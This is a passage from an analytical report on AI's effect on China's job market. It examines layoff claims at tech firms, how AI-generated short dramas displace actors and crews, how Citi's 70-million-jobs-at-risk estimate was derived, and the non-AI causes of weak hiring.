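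Rumours about other companies involved even deeper cuts. In late May 2026, screenshots on Chinese social media claimed that Meituan, the food delivery company, would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June. Meituan quickly denied it, Chen reported. In September, Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot unit, denied reports that it had laid off staff and halved its general-session team, according to TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026).

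Meituan could truthfully deny a plan to cut half of its product roles even if it were cutting a tenth of them, but a viral screenshot is poor evidence that it was cutting any. Chen's more modest claim, that companies from Baidu to Xiaomi had been trimming their teams, relied on technology recruiters and people inside the companies, who are better sources.

Caixin's *Xiaomi Cuts Jobs Across Divisions as Earnings Come Under Pressure* (2026) cites several insiders who said Xiaomi had been cutting jobs since March in its smartphone, car, internet and international businesses. The cuts covered research and development, testing, product management and marketing. AI can do some of this work, but the insiders attributed the cuts to a sharp fall in profit.

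### What the headcounts show

Much larger numbers circulated in July 2026. *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, repeated a report in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu had laid off more than 130,000 people in 18 months. Alibaba's headcount had supposedly fallen by 34%, from about 194,000 to 128,000.

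The OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the same total and calls AI the primary cause. AI wrote the summary, and the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's view. The entry shows how far the claim had spread but adds no independent support for it.

Alibaba accounts for about half of the 130,000 (66,000), so its figures matter most. A third of its staff left the payroll in 2025, according to a Rest of World article by Kinling Lo, summarised in PulseAugur's *China's tech giants quietly cut jobs amid AI pivot and economic pressures*. This matches the 34% in the Daily Mirror, so the Mirror's two figures are probably the totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Caixin's article on outsourced staff and its *China's Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers With Job Cuts* (2025) give two further dates.

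| Date | Alibaba employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 254,941 | Caixin |
| End of 2024 (probable date) | about 194,000 | IANS |
| 30 June 2025 | 123,711 | Caixin |
| End of 2025 (probable date) | about 128,000 | IANS |

If those dates are right, Alibaba lost about 70,000 employees in the first half of 2025, before OpenClaw existed, and gained about 4,000 in the second half.

In those months Alibaba completed the sale of two retail businesses, the hypermarket chain Sun Art (also called Gaoxin Retail) and the department store chain Intime. Alibaba attributed the fall in headcount mainly to the Sun Art sale in its annual report and said that new hires had offset part of it, according to Global Neighbours' reprint of the second Caixin article. Alibaba no longer counted Sun Art's employees as its own, so the 66,000 people whom the Daily Mirror described as laid off could include store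 workers who kept their jobs under the new owner.

Taken literally, "primarily" means more than half, so the Sun Art sale would account for more than 35,000 of the net decline of 70,000. The number could be much higher, and may even exceed 70,000, because Alibaba was also hiring. The explanation names only Sun Art, so Intime presumably played a smaller part.

The rest of the 130,000 is also doubtful. The Daily Mirror said that Baidu had cut nearly 10,000 people, but Rest of World put the company's decline in 2025 at nearly 7%. Baidu would have needed more than 140,000 employees for 10,000 to be 7% of its staff. It had far fewer, so the 10,000 must cover a longer period or be wrong.

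Even if the Baidu figure were right, the other three companies would have had to lose about 54,000 people between them to reach the total, and the report gives no numbers for any of them. Tencent grew from 105,417 employees in 2023 to 110,558 in 2024, shortly before the period began.

The Daily Mirror also said that the online retailer JD.com was planning about 12,000 job cuts. Osawa and Zhang wrote in *Deep Cuts Planned at China's JD.com*, a 2019 report in the technology publication The Information, that JD.com could cut up to 8% of its workforce of more than 150,000, or over 12,000 jobs. Chandler's Fortune commentary on JD.com, *Why Some of China's Hottest Tech Companies Are Cooling Off*, is also from 2019. The Daily Mirror probably presented a plan from before the pandemic as a new one caused by AI.

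Baidu's 7% fall in headcount is smaller than the cuts of 10–25% that its employees described. The cuts may have affected only some business lines, new hires may have replaced some of those who left, or many departures may have come after the end-of-year count. Annual headcount figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened, because they reflect only the net effect of hiring and departures.

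Headcounts also leave out most of the workers who, according to reporters, lose their jobs first. Alibaba's figures cover only full-time employees, and Caixin reports that the company relied more on outsourced workers as it reduced its full-time staff. Dismissing thousands of contractors would not change its headcount. The annual figures are therefore good evidence against the claim of 130,000 layoffs, but they do not contradict Liu's account.

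### AI as a reason and as a pretext

Many people suspect companies everywhere of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Investors may be happier to hear that a company is modernising than that it is short of money. *AI裁员背后* ("Behind AI layoffs"), an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), finds some truth both in this view and in the opposite one, that machines are taking jobs on a large scale.

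The suspicion applies most directly to the United States, where employers publicly give their reasons for layoffs. They attributed 142,393 job cuts announced between January and November 2026 to AI, or 21% of the total, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs surge 16-fold in November as a wave of restructuring reaches non-tech companies"). TMTPost points out that no one has independently checked whether AI replaced these workers.

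Large Chinese companies have the opposite incentive, because Beijing does not want AI to cause visible unemployment. Reports on individual companies mostly give financial reasons for the cuts, although the Daily Mirror wrote that the companies had announced them as part of a shift to AI. Baidu's layoffs followed a quarterly loss, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu starts layoffs after reporting third-quarter loss* (2025), and its advertising revenue was shrinking. Dao Insights' *Xiaomi job cuts reveal the cost of its EV and AI ambitions* lists rising chip prices, weaker consumer demand and strong competition. Neither company fits the Daily Mirror's claim that companies once cut staff to survive but now do so while profits grow.

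Such cuts were also common before generative AI. Reuters reported in the same article that Alibaba and Tencent cut tens of thousands of jobs in 2022, when regulators were cracking down on internet platforms. By the end of 2024, Alibaba had about 61,000 fewer employees than in March 2022.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. Dao Insights describes Xiaomi as trying to fund expensive long-term investments in electric cars and AI while protecting its profit margins. If the company dismisses a marketing manager to save money for AI research, the job loss is partly due to AI but is not displacement.

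In China, employers may use AI as a pretext more often with individual workers than in public statements. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes the reaction on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, to a dispute over a dismissal that an employer blamed on AI. Many users saw the case as one more attempt to avoid paying severance. Users said that most workers don't go to arbitration, partly because they fear a record of it will make it harder to find another job, and that an employer that loses may only have to pay the severance it already owed. These opinions aren't evidence of how often this happens, but the motive they describe is plausible.

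Many of the workers in Caixin's report said AI was not the only cause of layoffs. The main pressures were still falling revenue and the slow economy, but AI let struggling companies maintain their output with fewer people. Suppose a company with 100 customer service employees is losing money. Without AI, it could dismiss 10 of them before service became unacceptable, but AI lets it manage with 80, so it dismisses 20. AI made the second 10 dismissals possible, but if business had been good, the company might have kept all 100 employees and served more customers.

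One Chinese insurer did keep everyone. TMTPost takes the example from a September 2026 study for which the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, interviewed 21 Chinese companies and surveyed 1,591 workers. With AI, the insurer's 300 customer service employees increased the queries they handled from 6,000 a day to 15,000, or from 20 to 50 each. If the number of queries had stayed at 6,000, 120 people could have answered them all, so the other 180 jobs depended on the increase in queries. The figures come from the company itself, and customer service may be unusually easy to automate.

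### Whether the gains would justify the cuts

If AI lets each programmer do much more, a company can dismiss some of them and still produce as much software as before. The number it can dismiss depends on what it counts as output, and the results of two 2026 studies differ widely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so that measure showed no sign that the developers had met the target by writing worse code.

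Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so the additional releases may have been worth less to users than the earlier ones.

Suppose a company has 100 programmers and wants to keep its output constant. If it measures output by pull requests, which doubled, it needs 50 of them. If it uses coding activity at the top of the range, it needs 36. If it uses releases, it needs 77 and can justify cutting 23%. A department that dismissed 30% of its programmers, the top of Bloomberg's range, would release about 9% less software, because 70 people producing 30% more do the work of 91.

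This calculation is rough because the 30% is an average and some teams will gain far more. It also assumes that the remaining programmers work as well as they did before the cuts. They may not, since dismissed colleagues take their knowledge of the company's software with them, and someone still has to review and test the code that AI produces. If the company has also merged programming with design, the remaining programmers have less time for reviewing and testing.

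A manager who looks at pull requests or token counts can therefore easily overestimate how many people the company can do without. The streaming platforms in Caixin's report made a similar mistake when they dismissed contractors whose work still needed doing. But AI tools are improving quickly, and some companies may be cutting staff based on what they expect the tools to do next year.

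## How AI-generated video displaces actors and crews in short dramas

In short dramas, AI generates the finished video, so a studio can do without a film set and everyone who works on it. By contrast, a company that replaces some of its programmers with AI still needs people who can program.

Each episode of a short drama lasts one or two minutes, and the full story takes one to two hours to watch. The market grew from under 1 billion yuan in 2020 to about 100 billion in 2025, according to *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a Peking University report on the industry and its workforce. Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* reported that short dramas had 851 million users in China by May 2026.

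The Peking University team estimates that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025. About 450,000 worked in production, including writing, directing, lighting, makeup, sound and editing. Another 32,000 were principal actors and 207,000 were extras. No official count exists, so the team based its estimate on interviews, field visits and a model.

Few of these people worked full time. The team estimated that they worked 36.85 million days in total, or about 53 days each. When filming declines, most of them get fewer days of work without being dismissed.

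### From script to finished episode

Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes how Qidian Interactive, a studio in Wuxi, generates series with its own system. An employee types the word "script" and within seconds receives an outline that draws on viral topics and popular dramas. After a team leader checks the outline, the system writes dialogue and a storyboard, the shot-by-shot plan, so much of the writer's work becomes choosing and correcting what the system produces.

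Next, artists create the characters. They try out costumes and ask for more skin texture or "natural imperfections" to make a face look less artificial. The studio stores characters, locations, props and lighting setups for later productions. This stage replaces casting, makeup, costume fitting and set building. Some digital actors are based on a real person's face. Companies buy permanent rights to an actor's likeness for 100 to 1,500 yuan, according to *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), a report by China National Radio's website (央广网).

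Employees make the video clips by positioning the characters in a three-dimensional space and describing each shot, down to the lens and the length in seconds. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, costs around 1 yuan per second of footage, so a 100-minute series would cost about 6,000 yuan if every clip were usable at the first attempt. But the same settings can produce different pictures, so staff generate a shot again and again, which they call "drawing cards". Camera operators, lighting crews, stunt performers and actors have no part in this stage.

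AI also generates the voices, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), a repost of an Australian ABC report. These productions therefore have no work for a sound recordist. Some actors had to hand over voice recordings and data on their appearance to keep working, then lost their jobs anyway, according to a Financial Times report summarised in gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026).

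Qidian's prompts exclude music and subtitles, presumably because the studio adds them in editing. A separate model then rates the project on more than ten criteria, including cliffhangers, pace and the risk of problems with content review.

Many of the new jobs are also in editing. Recruitment of AI video editors rose 179% in a year, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Calls for a New AI Crew*. These jobs don't necessarily go to former film-set workers. One person now doing this work trained to restore ancient artefacts, and another studied landscape design.

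Directors can move into AI production more easily. Zhoutu Culture, a production company in Zhengzhou, offered many of its directors jobs in AI production, planning shots and guiding a team for about 30% less pay. Li Jun knew of roughly ten directors facing this choice, and eight accepted. Li learned the work in a day or two but refused the job because she preferred working with actors and cameras. The new jobs may not last either, since Qidian wants every employee to be able to make a drama alone.

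### Cost, crew and time

Published figures vary with how ambitious the series is. Several figures below come from an AI-written summary that Caixin publishes with its article *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). The summary's timeline includes unrelated events in Ukraine, so its numbers need support from other sources. *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了* (2026), from Yicai's Chinese-language service, 第一财经, gives similar figures for AI production.

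| Type of production | Cost per series (yuan) | People | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live action, 2025 | not given | 60–90 | 5–10 days' shooting | 张 and colleagues |
| Live action, 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | nearly 40 | 3–5 days' shooting after a week's preparation | Caixin |
| Low-budget live action, July 2026 | about 200,000 | core crew of about 30 | 3 days' shooting | Sixth Tone |
| AI-generated, 2026 | 70,000–80,000 at one company | 3–5 | 5–10 days in all | 第一财经 |
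| AI-generated, 2026 | under 100,000, sometimes under 20,000 | fewer than 10 | 3–7 days at larger companies | Caixin |

Comparing production days alone understates how much labour AI saves. A crew of 40 shooting for four days does 160 days of work, not counting preparation and editing, while a team of four using AI for seven days does 28.

Live-action companies have cut costs too, partly with AI. To film a character falling from the sky in Li's July production, an actor lay face down on a stone table in front of a small green screen, and AI added the clouds and the descent. The shot took less than 30 minutes, while wire work would have taken at least half a day. Most of the core crew stayed, but about ten stunt and effects jobs disappeared.

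### Jobs that AI cannot do but makes unnecessary

Makeup artists, drivers, costume assistants and crew cooks do manual work, so their jobs would have low AI exposure scores. AI-generated video can still displace them, because generated actors don't need makeup, transport, costumes or meals. Zhoutu closed its canteen, moved more than 20,000 costumes to make room for an AI studio and sold three luxury cars it had used as props.

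Studies that compare exposed with less exposed occupations would miss these job losses, or even count them in the comparison group. Actors and crews also can't keep their jobs by becoming good with AI tools, as a programmer might, because an extra who learns to write prompts has changed occupation.

The competition can also come from outside the company. Three people born after 2000 made *The Inverse Zone*, a mystery series whose first three episodes each received more than 1 million likes (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry*). An actor may lose work to such a team even if none of the producers who have hired her use AI. Zhoutu itself lost business before it cut jobs. Its output fell from as many as 200 series a month to around 30, and its full-time staff fell from more than 500 to about 200.

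### The 75% fall in live-action series

The number of live-action series fell about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026), an Associated Press report that cites only "Chinese media reports". Two months earlier, *一季度AI短剧占比超95%* (闪电新闻, 2026), a short item from a Chinese news service, gave the same figure for *kaiji*, the start of shooting, so the figure counts shoots, not filings with the regulator or releases. The item gives no source for the figure, and it is unknown whether AP relied on this item or another that repeated it.

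Releases of short dramas that weren't AI-generated fell much less in that quarter, by roughly a third. Companies released about 128,000 short dramas, more than 95% of them AI-generated, according to industry association data in *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026). That leaves about 6,000 others, compared with the Peking University team's figure for 2025 of more than 3,000 a month, or 9,000 a quarter.

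Both figures could be right, because companies were still releasing series they had filmed earlier. Data from the research firm DataEye, reported by Yicai in November, fit this explanation. New live-action series on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell from 5,161 in February to just over 2,800 in May and between 1,000 and 2,000 in June.

The figures from Hengdian, a town in Zhejiang with China's best-known film studios, are less consistent. Sina Finance's *横店短剧剧组缩水近八成* (2026) reports 150 short-drama crews there in August 2025 and 33 in May 2026, a fall of 78%. Yicai reports that Hengdian received 1,499 crews by the end of May, at least 50% fewer than a year earlier. That would mean about 600 a month in early 2025, more than the Peking University team's peak of 400–500. A fall of about 75% is plausible for the spring, but nobody has published the counts needed to confirm it for the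 first quarter.

Later figures conflict as well. Sixth Tone reports that live-action output recovered in the second quarter and that AI's share of releases was 64%. The ABC report cites government figures of about 1,600 AI releases a day in the first half of the year. Together these would imply tens of thousands of live-action series in three months, so the two figures must cover different things. In November, a Hengdian director still estimated that the town had 60–70% fewer short-drama crews than in 2025.

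The 95% share is a poor measure of lost work. According to Caixin's summary, the first-quarter total was nearly four times the total for all of 2025, so most AI series are additions that nobody would have filmed with actors.

### What actors and crews earn

Pay has fallen along with the amount of work. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster CCTV showing that, by July, leading actors' pay had dropped by more than half and mid-tier actors' pay by more than 80% on average. China National Radio found that actors in small featured roles, who used to earn up to 600 yuan a day, now earned 300. The highest price for permanent use of an actor's likeness equals five days' pay at that rate.

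Extras' pay was already low, so it had less room to fall. Sina Finance reported 90 yuan a day as a new low, but the Peking University team's range for 2025 already started at 80. Extras' main problem is finding work. A 22-year-old extra who had earned close to 10,000 yuan in good months told Sixth Tone that he had found one job in ten days, for 110 yuan.

Lower day rates and fewer jobs compound for people paid by the day. Jiang Yichen, a director whom Yicai interviewed, now earns 2,000–3,000 yuan a day, down from 5,000–6,000, and works on about one series a month, down from as many as three. His income has probably fallen by more than 80% from his busiest months.

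### The withdrawal of platform funding

Besides AI, live-action short dramas faced a funding cut from Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama platform. Hongguo had spent 2.5 billion yuan in 2025, guaranteeing producers 200,000–350,000 yuan per series, which was often enough to cover the whole cost. In late February 2026 it withdrew these guarantees from many small and midsize live-action projects. Caixin's summary mentions ambitious profit targets and an internal review that found the incentives too broad.

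Production costs were rising too. Liu Zun, head of DataEye's research institute, told Yicai that top actors' fees had reached 40–50% of some budgets without producing more hits. He thought AI had only accelerated a change that live-action companies already faced.

The effects of AI and the funding cuts are hard to separate because Seedance 2.0 came out in the same month as the cuts, and ByteDance was behind both. AI also affected filming before it could replace much of it. In Hengdian, producers heard about AI dramas at the end of 2025 and held back new projects. A Zhengzhou producer who switched to AI after losing Hongguo's money found the results better and cheaper, so restoring the funding would not necessarily bring that company back to live action.

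### Too many AI series and new support for actors

Gong Yu, chief executive of the video platform iQIYI, argues that cheaper production will greatly increase the number of creators and works (杨, 2026, *爱奇艺CEO龚宇：AI长片今秋或现爆款*). He has an interest in this outcome, but the increase in works has already happened. If each of the first quarter's roughly 122,000 AI series took four people seven days, they provided 3.4 million days of work, compared with a quarterly average of 9.2 million for the whole industry in 2025.

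That work may not pay a living. Insiders told Lv and colleagues that inexperienced companies entering the business face a 99% risk of losses or even bankruptcy. According to Caixin's summary, contract prices for AI series have dropped from 800–1,000 yuan a minute to 200, which is close to the cost of the computing. Some local governments subsidise computing power for AI studios, which encourages more companies to enter a crowded market.

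Evidence of an audience backlash is weak. 新浪乐迷公社's *短剧里的头部演员现在有多难？* (2026), an article written by AI, states that over 70% of users refuse to pay for AI characters, but it cites no survey. One AI series drew over 100 million views on Douyin within 12 hours, according to Xinhua's *AI Redefines China's Booming Micro Drama Industry* (2026). Even Oksana, an actress who told ABC that her work had almost disappeared, is "obsessed" with AI dramas. More of the complaints come from producers. Several companies told China National Radio that digital actors looked stiff and that repeated generation used up the savings from AI, and some went back to filming 90% of a new series with people.

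Platforms have also restored some funding for live action. In May, ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan and six major platforms announced plans to invest at least 6 billion, while regulators funded higher-quality productions in 11 provinces. On 10 November Douyin added a bonus for new live-action series, worth 20–30% of a series' early revenue from paid content, up to 100,000 yuan. The bonus mainly rewards series that already sell well, since a series needs at least 333,000 yuan in such revenue to receive the full amount, and one that earns the qualifying minimum of 5,000 yuan gets at most 1,500.

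*China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the broadcasting regulator restated its support for live-action series in November. The regulator also promised action against the unauthorised use of people's faces and voices, and told platforms to have humans review all content before release. That rule will create few jobs, because at one to two hours per series, 200 to 400 people could watch all 1,600 new AI series in one eight-hour day.

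## Where the figure of 70 million workers at risk comes from

Xiangrong Yu, chief China economist at the bank Citigroup (Citi), gave the figure of 70 million in April, seven months before Bloomberg's report, on the Citi podcast *China’s AI-Driven New Economy* (2026). He estimated that roughly three in ten Chinese jobs are highly exposed to AI and that displacement threatens about 70 million of them, which he described as 9.6% "out of that".

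The figure of 70 million is 9.6% of all jobs in China. Taken literally, Yu's wording means 9.6% of the exposed jobs, which would be only about 21 million. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026), an article published a day after the podcast, is clearer. It puts the share of jobs that AI could affect at roughly 31% and the share at risk of displacement at around 9.6%.

Citi therefore considers fewer than a third of the affected jobs to be at risk. The rest, about 21% of all jobs or more than 150 million, would change without disappearing. The article describes a framework that distinguishes substitution, where AI does the work instead of a person, from complementarity, where it makes a person's work more valuable. Citi probably used this distinction to get from 31% to 9.6%, but neither text explains the calculation, gives the cutoff for high risk, or says when the jobs might disappear. The article attributes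 the percentages only to "earlier macro work".

Another figure attributed to Citi, 13.6% for workers in their twenties, appears in neither text. It would put their risk at about 1.4 times the average, consistent with Yu's remark that young people and service workers are more exposed.

### One estimate or two

In June, Bloomberg attributed the figure of 70 million to Citi. The same article quoted Bloomberg Economics on a different question, whether China's high-tech and green industries would create enough jobs to make up for losses elsewhere. Bloomberg Economics expected tens of millions of new jobs by 2030 but thought many workers would lack the skills for them. In November, Prime attributed the 70 million to Bloomberg Economics and added the American figure of 45 million.

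Bloomberg Economics may have made its own calculation between June and November. The American figure suggests this, because neither of Citi's two texts contains an equivalent figure for the US, and a comparison of two countries normally uses the same method for both. Alternatively, Bloomberg may have paired Citi's figure for China with an American one from another source, and Prime may have credited both to Bloomberg Economics when it shortened the text.

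Bloomberg Economics has not published its method, assumptions or time horizon, so it isn't possible to tell whether it reached the 70 million figure independently of Citi. Until it does, the figure is best treated as a single estimate by Citi. Even separate calculations could agree just because they used similar exposure scores and the same official employment total.

### How an at-risk total is calculated

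Estimates of this kind usually start from exposure scores like those researchers use to sort job advertisements. The analyst chooses a cutoff score, classes the occupations above it as high-risk, and adds up the workers in those occupations.

Suppose a country has 100 million workers in three occupations:

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure score | At risk with a cutoff of 0.6 | At risk with a cutoff of 0.4 |
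|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 20 million | 0.65 | 20 million | 20 million |
| Shop assistants | 30 million | 0.45 | 0 | 30 million |
| Builders | 50 million | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 million | | 20 million | 50 million |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the number of workers counted as at risk from 20 million to 50 million. With a cutoff of 0.7, the number would be zero. Large occupations with scores near the cutoff affect the total most, because a small change in score can add or remove tens of millions of people.

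An analyst can also drop the cutoff and count work instead of workers. Multiplying each occupation's size by its score gives 13 million for the clerks, 13.5 million for the shop assistants and 5 million for the builders, a total of 31.5 million full-time jobs' worth of tasks. But this method implies that a worker whose occupation scores 65% would lose 65% of a job, which does not happen.

Real estimates are just as sensitive to the choice of cutoff. A widely cited 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues found that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers, a figure that HKU Business School's *Initial Efforts to Empirically Measure AI Activity* also cites. With a cutoff of a tenth of tasks, the share was about 80%. PwC avoids choosing a cutoff by ranking China's occupations and dividing them into four groups. This helps compare the groups but can't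 show how many jobs are at risk, because there will be a most exposed quarter however capable AI is.

More than a quarter of the positions newly advertised online in China since ChatGPT's release are highly exposed to substitution, according to *AI Restructures China's Labor Market, but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition*, Yicai's report on the ShanghaiTech study. The ShanghaiTech team doesn't treat all of these as high-risk, because it also scores each job for human complementarity (how much the job depends on people), which can protect a job despite high exposure.

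The broadest totals include everyone whose work might change. The head of the International Monetary Fund warned that AI may affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, a figure that covers productivity gains and changed roles as well as displacement, according to Caixin's *IMF Warns of AI ‘Tsunami’ as China Confronts High Youth Joblessness* (2025). Citi's 31% is therefore a closer comparison than its 9.6%.

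### From jobs at risk to jobs lost

To estimate job losses from the number of jobs at risk, an analyst also has to assume what share of those jobs employers will cut. MIT's *Estimated Workforce Effects of Automation from AI* (2023), a policy memo, estimated that generative AI exposed 12.8 million American workers to automation. Based on what had happened when manufacturers automated, it assumed that 13–25% of those jobs could disappear over 20 years or more. That would be 1.6–3.2 million jobs, or 1–2% of American employment. In the invented country, the same percentages would mean 2.6–5 million lost jobs among the 20 million clerks at risk.

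Citi published no such step for China, so the 70 million figure is not a forecast of job losses. Citi also surveyed 1,800 people in China and concluded that little of the risk had materialised, mainly because people were using AI on their own initiative and few employers had formally introduced it. The survey covered consumer chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about dismissals. Citi also published it in April, when the quiet layoffs that Reuters described had barely begun. In late October, though, Yicai's *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data* (2026) still reported a scholar's view that the effect was not visible in worldwide figures.

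The estimate has no timeframe, which matters as much as the total. If all 70 million jobs disappeared within five years, China would lose an average of 14 million a year, more than the 12 million new jobs the government aims to create in 2026. Over 20 years, the loss would average 3.5 million a year, and employers could make many of those cuts by not replacing people who retire. That would spare most current workers but leave fewer openings for young people.

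The 70 million is also a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract any jobs that AI creates. The total would also be hard to check afterwards. Many migrant workers who lose a job in the city go back to their villages and probably never appear in the unemployment statistics, as The Star reported.

### Why the share is lower in China than in the United States

China's National Bureau of Statistics counted about 734 million employed people at the end of 2024. Applying Citi's 9.6% to that number gives 70.5 million, which is consistent with Citi's total of 70 million.

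The United States had about 163 million employed people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, so 45 million is about 28% of them. The same 45 million is 26% of the labour force of about 171 million, which includes the unemployed, and 30% of the 151 million workers in an MIT simulation described in Quartz's *AI is able to replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce*.

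An American worker is therefore almost three times as likely as a Chinese worker to be in the at-risk group. If the American share applied to China, the Chinese total would be about 200 million.

Farming is the most obvious reason for the difference, but it explains only a small part of it. About a fifth of Chinese workers farm, compared with under 2% of American workers, and language models can do little of a farmer's work. Even if none of the 70 million were farmers, though, they would make up just 12% of China's other workers, less than half the American share.

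Factory, construction and manual service jobs probably account for more of it. On an index developed by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, well-paid office jobs requiring a good education were more exposed than others, according to Caixin's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026), and such jobs are more common in the United States. Lower wages may also reduce the share in China, since a company saves less by replacing a lower-paid worker. This would affect the totals only if the estimates take costs into account, and neither Citi nor Bloomberg Economics has made public whether its estimate does.

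The number of workers at risk also depends on what counts as AI. An index of what language models can do would give most drivers a low score, but including self-driving vehicles could add millions of drivers to the total. Yu said that robotaxis could affect more than 10 million drivers in China.

The gap may also be large because the American figure is high. The MIT memo cited research implying that automation would displace 22–52 million American workers, but did not treat those numbers as realistic. The 12% in the MIT simulation would be about 18 million workers. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimated that 11 million Americans (range 6–16 million) in declining occupations may need to change jobs within a decade. That is about 7% of American workers, a smaller share than Citi's for China, but the two shares aren't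 directly comparable because McKinsey counted people who would have to change jobs, not jobs at risk. The comparison between 70 million and 45 million is reliable only if both numbers come from the same method.

### Older forecasts for China

Earlier estimates for China were far higher than Citi's. PwC's *The net impact of AI and related technologies on jobs in China* forecast that AI, robots, drones and self-driving vehicles would displace 204 million jobs between 2017 and 2037 but create 297 million, a net gain of 93 million. A paper in the China Economic Journal projected that AI would displace up to 278 million workers by 2049, according to Peking University's *Effect of AI on China's Labor Market* (2020). The journal paper did not estimate how many jobs AI would create. Citi wrote in a later article that in 2016 it and the World Bank had estimated that 77% of Chinese jobs were at risk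 from automation.

| Estimate | Jobs displaced or at risk | Share of employment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi and the World Bank, 2016 | not given | 77% | not given |
| PwC | 204 million | 26% | 2017–37 |
| Peking University, 2020 | up to 278 million | about 36% | by 2049 |
| Citi, 2026 | around 70 million | 9.6% | not given |

The PwC and Peking University totals differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. PwC's total averages about 10 million jobs a year over 20 years, while the Peking University total averages 9.6 million a year over the 29 years following the paper's publication in 2020.

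A more basic difference between Citi's new estimate and the older ones is who would be affected. The 2020 paper identified women, older people and those with little education or low incomes as most at risk. It projected that AI would displace 39.5% of rural workers and 32.7% of urban ones. Citi now considers young people and service workers more exposed.

Before ChatGPT, forecasters mostly considered machines that could do routine and physical work, which made China look more vulnerable than richer countries. In the 2016 study, China's figure was 77%, compared with an average of 57% for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. PwC expected AI to displace 26% of jobs in China and 20% in the United Kingdom. Since language models became able to do office work, China has looked less vulnerable than richer countries because many of its jobs are on farms and in factories.

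The period PwC's forecast covers is almost half over. Its predicted net gain of 93 million jobs depends on AI making companies more productive, which raises incomes, so that people spend more and companies hire more workers to meet the demand. If AI created a third fewer jobs than PwC assumed, the gain would become a loss of about 6 million.

Total employment in China has fallen by more than 20 million since 2017, according to official figures. This doesn't disprove the forecast, because the working-age population is shrinking and employment might have fallen further without AI. But it makes an additional 93 million jobs less plausible, since there would be too few people to fill them. Stronger demand for workers might instead raise wages.

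PwC expected services to gain 97 million jobs, more than the total net increase, and farming to lose 22 million. Services have long absorbed workers manufacturers no longer need, but Yu warned that AI is now putting pressure on services too. If he is right, AI threatens the industries that PwC expected to provide most of the new work.

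## How much of the weak job market is due to AI

China's job market was weak before companies used AI on a large scale, and the earlier causes remain. CNA's *How AI is reshaping China's job market* (August 2026) attributed the country's slowing growth to weak consumer spending, uncertainty about jobs and the long housing downturn, and described AI as a further concern.

### The causes other than AI

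The property slump that began in 2021 reduces employment in two ways. Developers start fewer projects, so they need fewer builders and, later, fewer decorators and sales staff. Homeowners whose flats lose value feel poorer and spend less, so shops and restaurants hire fewer people.

In the first ten months of 2025, property investment fell 14.7% from a year earlier and new construction starts fell 19.8%, according to investingLive's *China Oct Retail Sale (YoY) 2.9%* (2025). The floor area sold fell 6.8%. Since buildings take years to finish, the steeper fall in starts meant less work for builders in 2026 and beyond. investingLive's *ICYMI China home prices steepest fall in a year* (2025) reported that new home prices fell 0.45% in October 2025, a pace of more than 5% a year, and that economists still considered housing the biggest drag on the economy. A year later, IANS's *Unemployment surges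 in China as economy slows* (2026) attributed large-scale unemployment to the collapse of property and other key sectors, though it was relaying another outlet's report.

Household demand was weak too. Retail sales grew 2.9% in October 2025, compared with 4.3% over the first ten months of the year. Consumer prices rose 0.2% in October after an earlier decline, according to China Daily (2025). Falling prices reduce employers' profits because wages, rent and loan payments don't fall with them. If a restaurant spends 95 yuan for every 100 it takes in, a 3% drop in its prices cuts its profit from 5 yuan to 2, even if it serves just as many meals.

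Economic growth then slowed more than expected in the second quarter of 2026, to below the government's target of 4.5–5%, according to Bloomberg's July article, *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads*. Wu (2026), in *China's youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*, wrote that wars and geopolitical conflict had made it harder for young people to find work. In its April article, Bloomberg also linked weak hiring to the Middle East conflict, which had unsettled energy markets.

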